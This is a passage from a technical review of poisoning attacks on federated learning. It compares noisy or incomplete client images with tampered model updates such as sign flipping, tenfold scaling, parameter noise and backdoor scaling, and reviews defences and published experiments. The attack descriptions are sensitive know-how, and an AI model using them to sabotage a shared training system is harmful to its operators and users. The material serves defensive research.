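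These ratios also depend on how colourful the clean images are. In more vivid images the channels are less alike, and with $r = 0.7$ separate noise raises the variance of $R - G$ only about 6-fold. Separate noise also partly cancels when the image is converted to grayscale. Averaging the three channels cuts the noise from 0.30 to 0.17, so the difference variance of the grey image rises 11-fold instead of 30-fold. The server never sees the pixels, so these ratios don't show whether the extra disturbance in colour helps it detect an attack.

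Deliberate colour changes leave a different pattern from random noise, which destroys correlations but leaves the averages alone. In the attack described in *Accuracy is Not Enough* (Riya, Hoque and colleagues, 2025), malicious clients rotate hues, adjust brightness and contrast, or multiply a whole channel by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5. If a client multiplies red by 1.5 throughout an image, the average of $R - G$ moves from 0 to 0.25 before any clipping, but the correlations between neighbouring red values and between red and green stay the same.

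### Clipping and normalisation

The formulas so far can give a noisy pixel any value, even one darker than black, which real image files do not allow. *Noisier2Noise* (2019) explains that a realistic noisy image needs clipping, which sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, because light cannot be negative, sensors saturate and common file formats have a fixed range. It also notes that many studies skip clipping.

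Clipping removes little noise from a mid-grey pixel. At brightness 0.5, noise with $s = 0.3$ pushes the value past one of the limits about 10% of the time, and clipping reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 0.30 to 0.27. On a black pixel, half of the random numbers are negative, and clipping resets the resulting values to zero. The standard deviation falls to 0.18, and the average brightness rises by 0.12 because only the upward changes remain. White pixels darken by the same amount on average. *Benchmarking Denoising Algorithms with Real Photographs* (2017) demonstrates this bias with noise levels from a real phone camera, where the average of the clipped values differs greatly from the true brightness near black and white.

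According to *On the influence of clipping in lossless predictive and wavelet coding* (2023), clipped values form peaks at both ends of the brightness histogram. Clipping can also change colours that shared noise alone would have preserved. Adding 0.5 to every channel of the orange pixel gives 1.1, 0.9 and 0.7, and clipping the red value to 1.0 halves the gap between red and green.

The effect of clipping on texture depends on how many pixels have brightness values near 0 or 1. If the values follow a symmetric, single-peaked distribution between 0 and 1 with the example's standard deviation of 0.25, clipping reduces the rise in difference variance from 30-fold to roughly 20-fold. The neighbour correlation stays near 0.39.

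Normalisation matters more. Before training, experimenters commonly subtract the dataset's mean from every pixel and divide by the dataset's standard deviation. If a client adds noise of 0.3 after that step, the noise is 0.3 standard deviations, which is only 0.075 on the original scale of the example image. The neighbour correlation then falls only to 0.87, and the difference variance rises 2.8-fold instead of 30-fold. Scott and colleagues give the standard deviation of their noise but don't say when they added it or whether they clipped the result, so readers cannot tell which of these two corruptions they tested.

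Dropout without rescaling cannot push a pixel out of range, but the dropout functions in machine-learning libraries usually divide the surviving values by $k$ to keep the average constant. A client that used such a function on its images would turn a surviving pixel of 0.8 into 1.14.

### Images that are mostly black

Most pixels in an MNIST image are black background, so their values are already zero and dropout cannot change them. *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (2025) normalises MNIST with a mean of 0.1307 and a standard deviation of 0.3081, which give a rough idea of the proportion. An image with 15% of its pixels at brightness 0.86 and the rest black would have about the same mean and standard deviation. In a 784-pixel image, that is about 120 stroke pixels and 664 background pixels. Real strokes have grey edges, so the true number of non-black pixels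 is somewhat higher.

Dropping 30% of this image's pixels sets about 235 of them to black. About 199 of those were already black, so only 36 change, less than 5% of the image. In a photograph with no black pixels, the same dropout rate would change 30% of the pixels.

Noise also changes the background. After clipping, noise with $s = 0.3$ turns about 332 of the 664 background pixels some shade of grey and raises the average brightness of the whole image from 0.13 to 0.22. Dropout lowers the average to 0.09. The variance of the difference between two neighbouring background pixels is zero both in the clean image and after dropout. Noise raises it to 0.18, or 0.06 with clipping.

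The mean squared change per pixel allows a fairer comparison. For dropout it is $(1-k)(\sigma^2+\mu^2)$, and for unclipped noise it is $s^2$:

| | Photograph in the example | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, $s$ = 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 30% dropout | 0.094 | 0.034 |

Noise and dropout are almost equally strong on the photograph, but on MNIST dropout is only about a third as strong as noise. An experiment that applies 30% dropout to both MNIST and CIFAR-10 therefore corrupts them by different amounts, and any difference in the results may not be due to colour.

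Dropout does change the black background of an MNIST image if the client sets values to zero after normalisation. A black pixel then has the value −0.42, and zero stands for a dark grey of 0.13, so dropped background pixels turn grey.

Some corruptions leave black pixels unchanged by design. The code in *Detection and Prevention Against Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2022) picks 600 random positions in each image by default and multiplies each channel value there by a separate random factor between 0.5 and 1.5. This changes both texture and hue in a colour photograph, but only the strokes in an image of a digit, because the black background pixels have a value of zero and stay at zero when multiplied.

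Not all grayscale images have the black backgrounds of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. *Dead leaves and the dirty ground* (2012) reports that mammograms, which are grayscale, have a balance of broad and fine patterns like that of natural photographs, usually with an even greater share in the broad ones. A federation of hospitals may therefore see effects closer to those in the photograph example than to those on MNIST, at least where tissue fills the picture. Conversely, dropout would have little effect on a colour photograph of an object on a black background.

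### Standard descriptors of texture and colour

The difference variance covers only one distance and one pair of values at a time. Image researchers use several richer descriptors, and noise and dropout change each of them in a characteristic way.

The **power spectrum** of an image shows how much coarse and fine patterns each contribute to its variation. A pattern's spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles that fit across the picture, and its power is its contribution to the variance. In natural images, power falls roughly as $1/f^p$, where $f$ is the frequency. Simoncelli and Olshausen put $p$ near 2. *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) confirms this on 12,000 patches of photographs, while Randono's fit to the small STL10 images corresponds to a steeper fall, with $p$ near 3.

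Independent noise has equal power at every frequency, so it adds a flat floor to this falling curve. In a 32 × 32 image with standard deviation 0.25, noise with standard deviation 0.3 exceeds the image's power in all patterns finer than about six cycles across the picture if $p = 2$, or about four if $p = 3$. In both cases, the noise is stronger than the image at about nine-tenths of the frequencies, but the remaining tenth holds most of what makes the picture recognisable at a glance. Dropping 30% of pixels halves the image's own power at every frequency and also adds a flat floor.

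**Local binary patterns** record which of a pixel's eight neighbours are darker than it is. Each darker neighbour gets a 0 and each of the others a 1, forming an eight-digit code. A histogram then counts how often each code occurs in a region. Only the order of brightness matters, so brightening a whole image or rescaling a channel leaves the codes unchanged unless clipping or rounding creates ties. Noise changes the codes drastically because it reverses many of the brightness comparisons. In the worked example, assuming bell-curve distributions, noise of 0.3 reverses about 44% of the comparisons between neighbours. At 50%, the codes would be unrelated to the original image.

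Dropout has a more specific effect, giving every dropped pixel the code 11111111 because no neighbour can be darker. At 30% dropout, at least 30% of pixels therefore have this code. However, the empty background in clean MNIST images also produces it. Local ternary patterns, a related descriptor, treat neighbours within a chosen threshold of the central pixel as equal to it. This helps with faint grain, but noise of 0.3 would exceed any threshold small enough to preserve ordinary texture.

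**Channel covariance** summarises colour in a 3 × 3 table holding the variance of each channel and the covariance of each pair. From this table, a standard calculation finds the directions in which colours vary most. For photographs of foliage, Simoncelli and Olshausen report work by Ruderman and others in which these directions matched overall brightness, blue against yellow, and red against green. (That study used the responses of the eye's three types of colour receptor instead of red, green and blue values.)

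If all three channels have a standard deviation of 0.25 and every pair has a correlation of 0.9, brightness accounts for 93% of the total variance. Separate noise in each channel reduces this share to 58%, and dropping single channel values reduces it to 52%. Shared noise and whole-pixel dropout both raise it to 97%, so either a rise or a fall in the brightness share can be a sign of corruption. The table does not account for where pixels are, so shuffling all the pixels of an image would not change its values.

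Riya and colleagues use a colour descriptor that does depend on position. It compares the average red, green and blue values in the part of the image that most influences the model's prediction with the averages in the rest. Their attack deliberately reduces this contrast. Unclipped random noise hardly changes the contrast, because noise of 0.3 shifts each average by only about 0.02 over a region of 300 pixels.

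## How does corrupting the data differ from tampering with the update?

An attacker who controls a client's software can send any update. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) points out that such an attacker can reproduce every data-level attack by training on the poisoned data. An attacker who can change only the data generally cannot reproduce every model-update attack, because training on valid images and labels can produce only some updates.

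### The updates that data can produce

Take a one-layer model that looks at images of only two pixels, with values $x_1$ and $x_2$ between 0 and 1. It predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, or $w \cdot x$ for short, and its loss is the squared gap between the prediction and the label $y$. One training step on one image changes the weights by

$$\Delta = 2\eta\,(y - w \cdot x)\,x$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The update is the image itself multiplied by a single number. A black pixel therefore leaves its weight unchanged, and because no pixel is negative, one image cannot raise one weight and lower the other. The limits on pixel values and labels also limit the size of the step. An attacker who writes the update directly faces none of these restrictions.

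Several images give a data attacker more freedom than one. An image with only the first pixel lit and a high label raises $w_1$, and an image with only the second pixel lit and a low label lowers $w_2$. More images also add training steps, so the update can grow. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that a client's update grew steadily longer as they gave the client more examples with flipped labels.

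Larger networks also limit the gradients an image can produce. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a unit that outputs the larger of its two inputs. Its gradient with respect to either input is always 0 or 1, so no image can make it 7. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, point out that a CIFAR-10 image gives the attacker 3,072 values to choose, far fewer than the parameters in a typical network. The network that McMahan and colleagues trained on such images had about a million parameters, or more than 300 for every value in one image.

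### Sign flipping, scaling and parameter noise

Model-update attacks usually start from the update $\Delta$ that honest training would have produced. The simplest ones send one of these instead:

$$\text{sign flipping: } -c\,\Delta \qquad \text{scaling: } c\,\Delta \qquad \text{parameter noise: } \Delta + \epsilon$$

Here $c$ is a positive number, greater than 1 for scaling, and $\epsilon$ holds a separate random number for each parameter, with mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$. *Federated Learning with Energy-Based Structured Probabilistic Inference* (Kirilenko, Fenoglio and colleagues, 2026) uses $c = 2$ for sign flipping and $c = 10$ for scaling. *SRFed* (Lu, 2026) uses parameter noise with $\tau = 0.5$. In a network with a million parameters, that noise vector has a length of about 500.

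Papers differ in whether "sign flipping" negates the update or the whole trained model. *Beyond Parameter Space* (Konstantin, Zachow and Mukhopadhyay, 2026) defines it as $-\alpha\theta$, where $\theta$ is the whole trained model. Suppose a parameter starts at 2.00 and honest training raises it to 2.10. Flipping the update gives 1.90, while flipping the model with $\alpha = 1$ gives −2.10, which amounts to an update of −4.10. Results under the two definitions are therefore not comparable.

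The two-pixel model shows how these attacks compare with corrupted data. Let both weights be 0.5, the image (0.8, 0.4), the label 1 and the learning rate 0.25. The prediction is 0.6, which is 0.4 too low, so an honest step changes the weights by (+0.16, +0.08). The values in the table are calculated, and the rows for input noise and dropout average many random draws, while the row for parameter noise uses a single draw.

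| What the client does | Update | Length relative to honest | Change of direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains honestly | (+0.16, +0.08) | 1.0 | 0° |
| Adds noise to the pixels, $s$ = 0.3 | (+0.14, +0.06) | 0.8 | 4° |
| Drops 30% of pixel values | (+0.13, +0.07) | 0.8 | 3° |
| Changes the label from 1 to 0 | (−0.24, −0.12) | 1.5 | 180° |
| Flips the sign, $c$ = 2 | (−0.32, −0.16) | 2.0 | 180° |
| Scales the update, $c$ = 10 | (+1.60, +0.80) | 10.0 | 0° |
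| Adds parameter noise, $\tau$ = 0.5 | (+0.76, −0.22) | 4.4 | 43° |

A single noisy image can produce an update quite different from the average, but a client trains on hundreds of images, so most of the randomness cancels out. A client adds parameter noise only once, after training, so only the server's averaging across clients reduces it.

Averaging also weakens sign flipping. If all clients are equally weighted and would have sent the same update $\Delta$, but a share $q$ of them sends $-c\,\Delta$ instead, the average is $(1 - q(1+c))\,\Delta$. With 20% malicious clients and $c = 2$, training moves in the right direction at 40% of its normal speed, and it stops when a third of the clients are malicious. If the same 20% had added noise to their pixels instead, the average update in the example would keep 97% of its length.

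Scaling an honest update makes the model overshoot. On its own, the scaled update in the table would raise the prediction from 0.6 to 2.2. Attackers more often use scaling to amplify an update that is already malicious, such as one carrying a backdoor.

The wrong label in the table reverses the update much as sign flipping does, and it can do more damage later in training. Once the model predicts 0.95, the error with the correct label is 0.05, and sign flipping with $c = 2$ produces an update equivalent to an error of −0.10. With the wrong label, the error is −0.95, so the update is almost ten times as large as the flipped one.

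### Why random noise is a weak attack

The small effect of noisy pixels in the table follows from a general result for linear regression, where the prediction is a weighted sum of any number of pixels. Adding noise $e$ to the pixels changes the prediction by $w \cdot e$. This change has mean zero and variance $s^2\|w\|^2$, where $\|w\|^2$ is the sum of the squared weights. The average squared error is therefore

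$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y - w\cdot(x+e))^2\big] = (y - w\cdot x)^2 + s^2\|w\|^2$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second is the penalty used in ridge regression, a standard method that keeps weights small so that a model does not rely too much on chance patterns in its training data. So noise changes the average update only by pulling each weight towards zero. In the example, the pull is $2 \times 0.25 \times 0.09 \times 0.5$, or about 0.02 per weight.

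If only some clients add noise, the penalty in the average loss shrinks with their share. When 30% of clients add noise of 0.3, the penalty is the same as if every client had added noise of 0.16.

The penalty does not affect all patterns in an image equally. For uncorrelated patterns, the best weight on a pattern with variance $\lambda$ shrinks by the factor

$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda + s^2}$$

When a linear model is trained on noisy images, a broad pattern with ten times the variance of the noise keeps 91% of its weight, while a fine pattern with a tenth of the noise's variance keeps 9%. Since photographs vary mostly in broad patterns, the model loses fine detail first.

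For random feature dropout, which keeps each pixel with probability $k$, the same calculation gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y - w\cdot(mx))^2\big] = (y - k\,w\cdot x)^2 + k(1-k)\sum_j w_j^2 x_j^2$$

where $m$ is again the random mask. Each squared weight now counts in proportion to the squared brightness of its pixel, so a black pixel adds nothing to the penalty. Dropout also shrinks the average prediction to a fraction $k$ of its value. With 30% of pixels missing, 0.6 becomes 0.42.

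Training makes up for this by raising the weights, so the model predicts too high a value when given a complete image. If a great many pixels carry the same information, the prediction can be up to $1/k$ times the correct value, or 43% too high here. That would matter for a model that estimates a quantity, but a classifier that picks the class with the highest score gives the same answer when all its scores are too high by the same factor.

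Real image classifiers have many layers and a different loss, so these formulas are only a guide. Weak noise still acts similarly in them, penalising a network when small changes in its input cause large changes in its output. Engineers sometimes add noise during training for this purpose.

### When random corruption does more damage

Heavy noise can harm the model even if it acts like the penalty in ridge regression. Once the noise variance $s^2$ exceeds the variance of the patterns that distinguish the classes, the penalty suppresses useful weights along with useless ones. In a deep network, heavy noise can also push the internal units into ranges where the weak-noise approximation no longer holds.

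The formulas assume that the weights do not depend on the particular noise in the images. This holds if the client draws new noise on every pass, but not if it saves the noisy images and trains on them repeatedly, because the model can then learn the noise along with the pictures. A client with 600 CIFAR-10 images has only 600 labels to fit, and even a one-layer model has 3,072 weights. With enough passes, it could fit every label exactly without learning anything that helps on new images. Other clients have different noise, so averaging dilutes what this client's model has memorised, but its update also contains less useful information.

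Wrong labels change the direction of training, while random noise with correct labels does not on average. Suppose a two-class problem uses the labels −1 and +1, and a client flips a random share $p$ of them. If the correct label is $y$, the average label becomes $(1-2p)\,y$. At $p = 0.3$, the client still trains the model in the right direction, but towards only 40% of the correct value. When $p$ is above 0.5, it trains the model in the wrong direction.

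Shejwalkar and colleagues combine noise and wrong labels in their own data attack. They flip the labels of a malicious client's images and then make noisy copies to increase the number of examples with flipped labels. These labels determine the direction of the update.

### Experiments with both kinds of attack

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) made an early direct comparison of the two attacks in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*. They spread 6,000 MNIST images over 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and trained a one-layer classifier. For the data attack, they gave the attacker access to every client's data and ran one graphics card for ten days to find the 240 most harmful examples. Under plain averaging, these examples raised the test error from 10% to 15%. Tampered updates raised it to 54%, although the attacker in that case knew only the data on its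 own 20 clients.

The trimmed mean, a defence that discards the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging, narrowed the gap. Its error was 12% without an attack, 13% with the poisoned data and 27% with the tampered updates.

Kirilenko and colleagues tested noisy images, noisy labels and tampered updates in a single code base. Their method, FedCRF, gives each client a reliability score and reduces the weight of clients with low scores. One version uses only the updates, comparing each one's direction, distance and length with those of other clients' updates. The second version tests each client's model on ten labelled images per class that the server holds. In both versions, the scores of similar clients influence each other.

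In the noise test, 30% of clients trained on images with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 added after normalisation. That is about 0.25 on the original brightness scale for a photograph like the one in the earlier worked example. The datasets were CIFAR-10, FEMNIST (grayscale handwritten characters, grouped by writer) and Fed-ISIC2019 (photographs of skin lesions from six medical centres). The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

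| Dataset | Plain averaging, clean | Plain averaging, noisy | FedCRF with updates only, noisy | FedCRF with test images, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.5 | 77.5 | 80.8 | 82.7 |
| FEMNIST | 74.0 | 72.4 | 71.4 | 71.1 |
| Fed-ISIC2019 | 68.3 | 53.3 | 62.0 | 54.4 |

Noise of this strength clearly does harm, especially on the medical images, but the loss on FEMNIST is smaller than the variation between runs. The three datasets differ in content and in the network trained on them, as well as in colour.

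In the tampering tests on CIFAR-10, 20% of the clients were malicious. With the trimmed mean defence, accuracy was 73.9% under sign flipping and 82.8% when malicious clients relabelled one class as another. The attack success rate was 9.9% for relabelling and 95.7% for a backdoor attack in which malicious clients scaled up their updates tenfold. The backdoor also relied on a trigger in the images, so scaling may not explain the whole difference.

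Kirilenko and colleagues do not establish whether noisy images do less harm than sign flipping. They report no result for plain averaging under tampering, and their tests of the two attacks used different shares of malicious clients.

Their reliability scores do show how visible each attack is to a server that has only the updates:

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Reliability score of the malicious or corrupted clients |
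|---|---|
| Sign flipping, or scaling a backdoor update | Near zero from the first round |
| 80% of labels wrong | Near zero by round 8 |
| 50% of labels wrong | Near zero by round 15 |
| Noisy images | 0.15 to 0.2, against about 0.3 for clean clients |

Noisy images left the faintest trace of these attacks, but tampered updates can also be hard to spot if the attacker designs them to resemble honest ones. In an attack called "A Little Is Enough", malicious clients estimate the average honest update and shift each parameter by a modest multiple of the spread among honest clients. Against this attack, the updates-only version of FedCRF at its default settings gave the malicious 20% of clients about 23% of the total weight. The version with test images eventually identified them, and their scores were near zero by round seven.

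Lu compared label flipping with parameter noise on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using 20 clients, up to half of them malicious. On MNIST, malicious clients relabelled every 0 as a 4. With the more uneven data split and half the clients malicious, every existing method tested recognised almost no zeros, yet their overall accuracy stayed above 80%. Lu's system, SRFed, still recognised 70% of the zeros. It compares each layer of a client's model with the same layer of the shared model, groups similar clients together and discards the least consistent group.

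Parameter noise damaged all classes at once. On MNIST, every method stayed above 90% accuracy with up to 20% malicious clients, but at 30% or more, only SRFed and the median did. On CIFAR-10, most methods fell below 30% accuracy as the share of malicious clients rose. A few attackers achieve little because averaging shrinks their noise. If four of 20 equally weighted clients add independent noise of 0.5, the average contains noise of only 0.05 per parameter, rising to 0.08 with ten such clients. Lu did not test noisy images.

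### How long the effects last

An attacker who corrupts a client's images only has to do it once. The images stay on the device and affect training every time the server picks that client. Tampering with updates requires malicious software that keeps running and stays compatible with the training system, but it lets the attacker adapt from round to round. Shejwalkar and colleagues expect the effects of such repeated attacks to last throughout training, while the effects of poisoning the data once may fade quickly.

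Much depends on how often the server picks a malicious client. If it picks 50 clients per round from a very large population, and one client in a thousand is malicious, about one round in 20 includes an attacker. If one in ten thousand is malicious, about one round in 200 does.

An attacker who tampers with updates may need only one round. Against plain averaging, Shejwalkar and colleagues multiply the malicious update by an arbitrarily large constant, such as $10^{20}$, which destroys the shared model the first time the server includes it. A client that only corrupts its images can't scale its update directly. It can increase its influence only by adding more examples or training for more steps, and a server can limit both.

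### Which threat is more realistic?

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that data poisoning is the more plausible threat to large systems, but a weak one. They sort attackers by whether the attacker can tamper with updates or only with data, knows the current model, and can adapt during training. They consider only two of the eight combinations realistic. One attacker poisons the data once without knowing the model, and the other knows the model and tampers with updates repeatedly. They dismiss an attacker who knows the model but poisons only data, because anyone who has broken into the device to read the model could do more damage by tampering with the update.

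They argue that large-scale tampering is impractical because of its cost. They estimate that a suitable phone costs about $25. Controlling 0.01% of a billion installations would take 100,000 phones, or $2.5 million before staff costs. The attacker would also have to evade malware detection and keep up with changes to the training software. They point out that a team capable of this could make money more directly by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud.

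One study compared the two attacks on CIFAR-10 under plain averaging. Poisoning the data of 0.1% of clients lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 85.1%, while tampering with the updates of 0.01% of clients lowered it to 82.9%. The data attack did less damage even though each malicious client trained on 50,000 examples, compared with about 50 for an honest client. The study recommends limiting the size of each client's dataset as a simple and effective defence.

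Two features of these experiments make the systems look safer than they may be. Shejwalkar and colleagues score an attack by the highest accuracy the model reaches at any point in training, so an attack that wrecks the model halfway through is still scored on the model's earlier accuracy. They also conclude that data poisoning has no effect in federations of banks or hospitals, but in their test a small share of the customers or patients supplied the bad data. The test did not cover a hospital whose own scanner corrupts every image.

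Critics reply that an attacker may not need to buy phones. Fang and colleagues note that an attacker could control a large share of clients by registering many fake devices. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) cites Facebook's report that it removed around 6 billion fake accounts in 2019. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that production systems already block fake accounts, and say that an operator who cannot block them should fix that before using federated learning.

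Data poisoning may be as powerful as tampering with updates. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved this for a class of systems in which each user has a personal model tied to a shared one and the loss is convex, meaning that every local minimum is also a global minimum. If an attacker can steer the shared model to a chosen target by sending false gradients that converge over time, then there is a dataset that brings the model arbitrarily close to the same target. In linear regression, a single example is enough, although its values must grow with the number of users. On MNIST, a data attack with 2,000 crafted examples was effective against 60,000 honest ones.

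The theorem allows the attacker as much data as the attack requires, while the attacker in Fang and colleagues' experiment had only 240 examples. This may explain why their data attack was weak even though their model was also convex. The theorem also does not cover deep networks in general. Farhadkhani and colleagues extend it only to the last layer of a network whose other layers are already trained and fixed, and only if the attacker can create an image that produces any chosen internal representation.

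Bouaziz and colleagues studied an attack on deep networks in which the attacker computes a harmful gradient, then searches for images and labels that produce a similar one, repeating the search at every training step. On CIFAR-10, this reduced a network to random guessing with as little as 1% poisoned examples, though such attacks were less effective overall than sending the harmful gradients directly. The attacker needs access to the current model at each step and data similar to the other participants'.

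Shejwalkar and colleagues would object that an attacker with this much access should simply tamper with the update, but that holds only if nobody checks the client's work. Farhadkhani and colleagues point out that a client with poisoned data can hand over its whole dataset and prove that it carried out every calculation correctly. Poisoning the data may therefore be the attacker's only option when a system verifies the training itself.

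Random noise and missing pixels are still not a strong attack. Farhadkhani and colleagues started from random images to build their crafted examples for MNIST, but they moved those images close to the boundaries between classes and labelled them according to the model they wanted the system to learn. A client that adds random noise to its photographs and keeps the correct labels has no such control over what the shared model learns.

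## How much harm do noisy or incomplete data do?

The effect of noisy images on accuracy varies between experiments. In one, accuracy rose slightly even when eight in ten clients had noisy images. In others, it fell by 0.3 to 15 percentage points when three in ten did. The experiments differ in the strength of the noise, in how many of a client's images had it, and in whether the client drew new noise each time it used an image.

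### Noisy images and wrong labels compared

Scott and colleagues at the University of Glasgow ran the most direct comparison between noisy images and wrong labels. Ten clients trained ResNet-20, a 20-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 or SVHN for 50 rounds, with all ten taking part in every round. In some runs, the corrupt clients added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to a fixed selection of their images. In others, they gave those same images random wrong labels.

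The number of corrupt clients was 2, 4, 6 or 8, and each corrupted 20%, 40% or 60% of its examples. The team ran every combination nine times, using three degrees of unevenness in the data and three random seeds, for 450 runs in all. The table shows the percentage accuracy on clean test images. Without corruption, accuracy was 69.7% on CIFAR-10 and 93.2% on SVHN.

| Corrupt clients out of 10 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
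|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% of labels wrong | 66.8 | 63.1 | 57.4 | 52.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% of labels wrong | 65.9 | 58.5 | 50.3 | 40.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 60% of labels wrong | 64.6 | 55.2 | 43.4 | 31.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 60% of images noisy | 70.4 | 70.8 | 70.8 | 70.8 |
| SVHN, 20% of labels wrong | 92.4 | 90.1 | 86.2 | 82.4 |
| SVHN, 40% of labels wrong | 92.0 | 88.6 | 81.1 | 73.1 |
| SVHN, 60% of labels wrong | 91.6 | 86.8 | 75.4 | 59.5 |
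| SVHN, 60% of images noisy | 93.4 | 93.6 | 93.7 | 93.6 |

Wrong labels lowered accuracy by up to 39 points on CIFAR-10 and 34 on SVHN. Noise raised accuracy by 0.2 to 1.4 points in all 24 combinations, including those where almost half of the training images were noisy. Scott and colleagues suggest that the noise acted as data augmentation, a common practice of training on altered copies of images to make a model more robust.

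The small gains are weak evidence that noise improves accuracy, and it is safer to conclude that noise did no measurable harm. All 12 noise results on each dataset share one clean baseline, so if the clean runs came out half a point low by chance, every noise result would look like an improvement. The accuracy figures are also the best from the last ten rounds, which would hide any instability that noise caused.

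Wrong labels did more damage when they were spread over more clients. If all clients hold equal amounts of data, two corrupt clients with 60% wrong labels and six with 20% both make 12% of all labels wrong. Yet accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 64.6% with two corrupt clients and 57.4% with six. The gap also appears on SVHN, and at overall shares of 16% and 24%. With two corrupt clients on CIFAR-10, making 20% of their labels wrong lowered accuracy by 2.9 points, and raising that share to 60% lowered it by only another 2.2.

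### The less harmful corruption is the one that uncertainty scores detect

Scott and colleagues also measured how well different scores identify corrupted examples. One score, expected entropy, depends only on the image and is high when the model spreads its probability over many classes. Another, the loss, is high when the model gives a low probability to the label supplied with the image.

Suppose a model gives a clear photo of a dog a 90% probability of being a dog and divides the other 10% equally among nine classes. For a noisy copy, it gives "dog" only 50%. The scores are then:

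| Example | Entropy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Clear photo, labelled "dog" | 0.54 | 0.11 |
| Clear photo, labelled "frog" | 0.54 | 4.50 |
| Noisy photo, labelled "dog" | 1.79 | 0.69 |

The wrong label leaves the entropy unchanged because the photo is the same, while noise raises both the entropy and the loss. The measured detection AUCs follow this pattern. In the next table, "single images" means ranking the corrupted and clean examples within one corrupt client, and "whole clients" means ranking the clients by their average scores. For whole clients, the study reports the share of examples where the model's prediction differs from the client's label, instead of the loss.

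| Corruption | Entropy, single images | Loss, single images | Entropy, whole clients | Error rate, whole clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, wrong labels | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10, noise | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| SVHN, wrong labels | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| SVHN, noise | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

On single images, entropy detects wrong labels no better than chance. It detects noise only modestly, and noise did no measurable harm. A server that relied on uncertainty alone could so penalise harmless clients and miss the ones that ruin the model.

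Noise is easier to detect in whole clients than in single images, probably because averaging over many images smooths out the differences between easy and hard ones. But clients also differ for reasons unrelated to corruption. In Scott and colleagues' control runs, which had no corruption, the AUC for the same clients lay between 0.36 and 0.67 on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, the lowest value was 0.45 and the highest 0.66. The AUC of 0.63 for wrong labels on CIFAR-10 falls within that dataset's control range, so it is no evidence that entropy detects wrong labels. The AUCs of 0.85 and 0.90 for noise are well above both control ranges.

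Noisy clients are harder to find when data are split unevenly. With the most uneven split, entropy's whole-client AUC for detecting noise was 0.76 on CIFAR-10 and 0.72 on SVHN. With the most even split, it was 0.92 on CIFAR-10 and 1.00 on SVHN.

Entropy's advantage over loss on noisy images is small, averaging 0.029 on CIFAR-10 and 0.014 on SVHN. With only two corrupt clients, loss did slightly better on CIFAR-10. Scores based on how much the model's 20 answers to the same image disagree reached 0.60 to 0.62 on noise. The model also had a component trained to estimate how noisy each image is. Its AUC was 0.52 on CIFAR-10 and 0.28 on SVHN, where it rated noisy images as less noisy than clean ones, which the team could not explain.

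Loss also becomes less useful for detecting bad data as more of the data is corrupted, which is when the damage is greatest. Its AUC for detecting wrong labels fell from 0.93 with the fewest wrong labels to 0.70 with the most on CIFAR-10, and from 0.98 to 0.86 on SVHN. A model trained on many wrong labels gradually learns to give them more probability, so their loss stands out less.

### Experiments in which noise did harm

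Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) included plain noise among the attacks they tested in *PCDM*. They picked 20 of 100 clients at random in each of 200 rounds. They trained a small network with two convolutional layers on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and networks with six convolutional layers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The table shows test accuracy in per cent with 30% malicious clients and IID data.

| Dataset | No attack | Light noise | Heavy noise | Salt-and-pepper noise | Label flipping |
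|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.7 | 98.3 | 98.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 88.0 | 86.6 | 85.6 | 86.4 | 85.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 76.3 | 74.1 | 73.1 | 74.0 | 72.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 55.7 | 50.0 | 48.6 | 49.6 | 46.7 |

With IID data, heavy noise lowered accuracy by 0.6 points on MNIST, 2.4 on Fashion-MNIST, 3.2 on CIFAR-10 and 7.1 on CIFAR-100. With non-IID data, the losses were 0.8, 2.0, 3.7 and 10.4 points. The table doesn't include run-to-run variation, but chance is unlikely to explain the losses, because accuracy under heavy noise with IID data fell on all four datasets each time the share of malicious clients rose, from none to 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%.

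Sun and colleagues conclude that all the attacks do more damage on harder tasks. That is true in percentage points, but if a model is wrong on only 1.3% of test images, even a large relative increase in errors is a small change in percentage points. The ranking is quite different when damage is measured as the percentage increase in errors. Heavy noise raised the number of errors by 46% on MNIST, 20% on Fashion-MNIST, 14% on CIFAR-10 and 16% on CIFAR-100.

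The performance drop on CIFAR-100 may be somewhat overstated. Light noise on 5% of clients lowered performance by 1.7 points, but doubling the share of malicious clients lowered it by only another 0.3. Heavy noise and salt-and-pepper noise caused similar early drops. All three are compared with the same no-attack figure of 55.7%, which may be high by chance.

The experiment also lacks a test in which the malicious clients send nothing. Each client had about 500 images, or five per class on CIFAR-100. Losing 30% of clients would leave 35,000 training images instead of 50,000, and that alone would probably lower accuracy. Some of the damage attributed to noise may therefore come from having fewer good images.

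### Why the results differ

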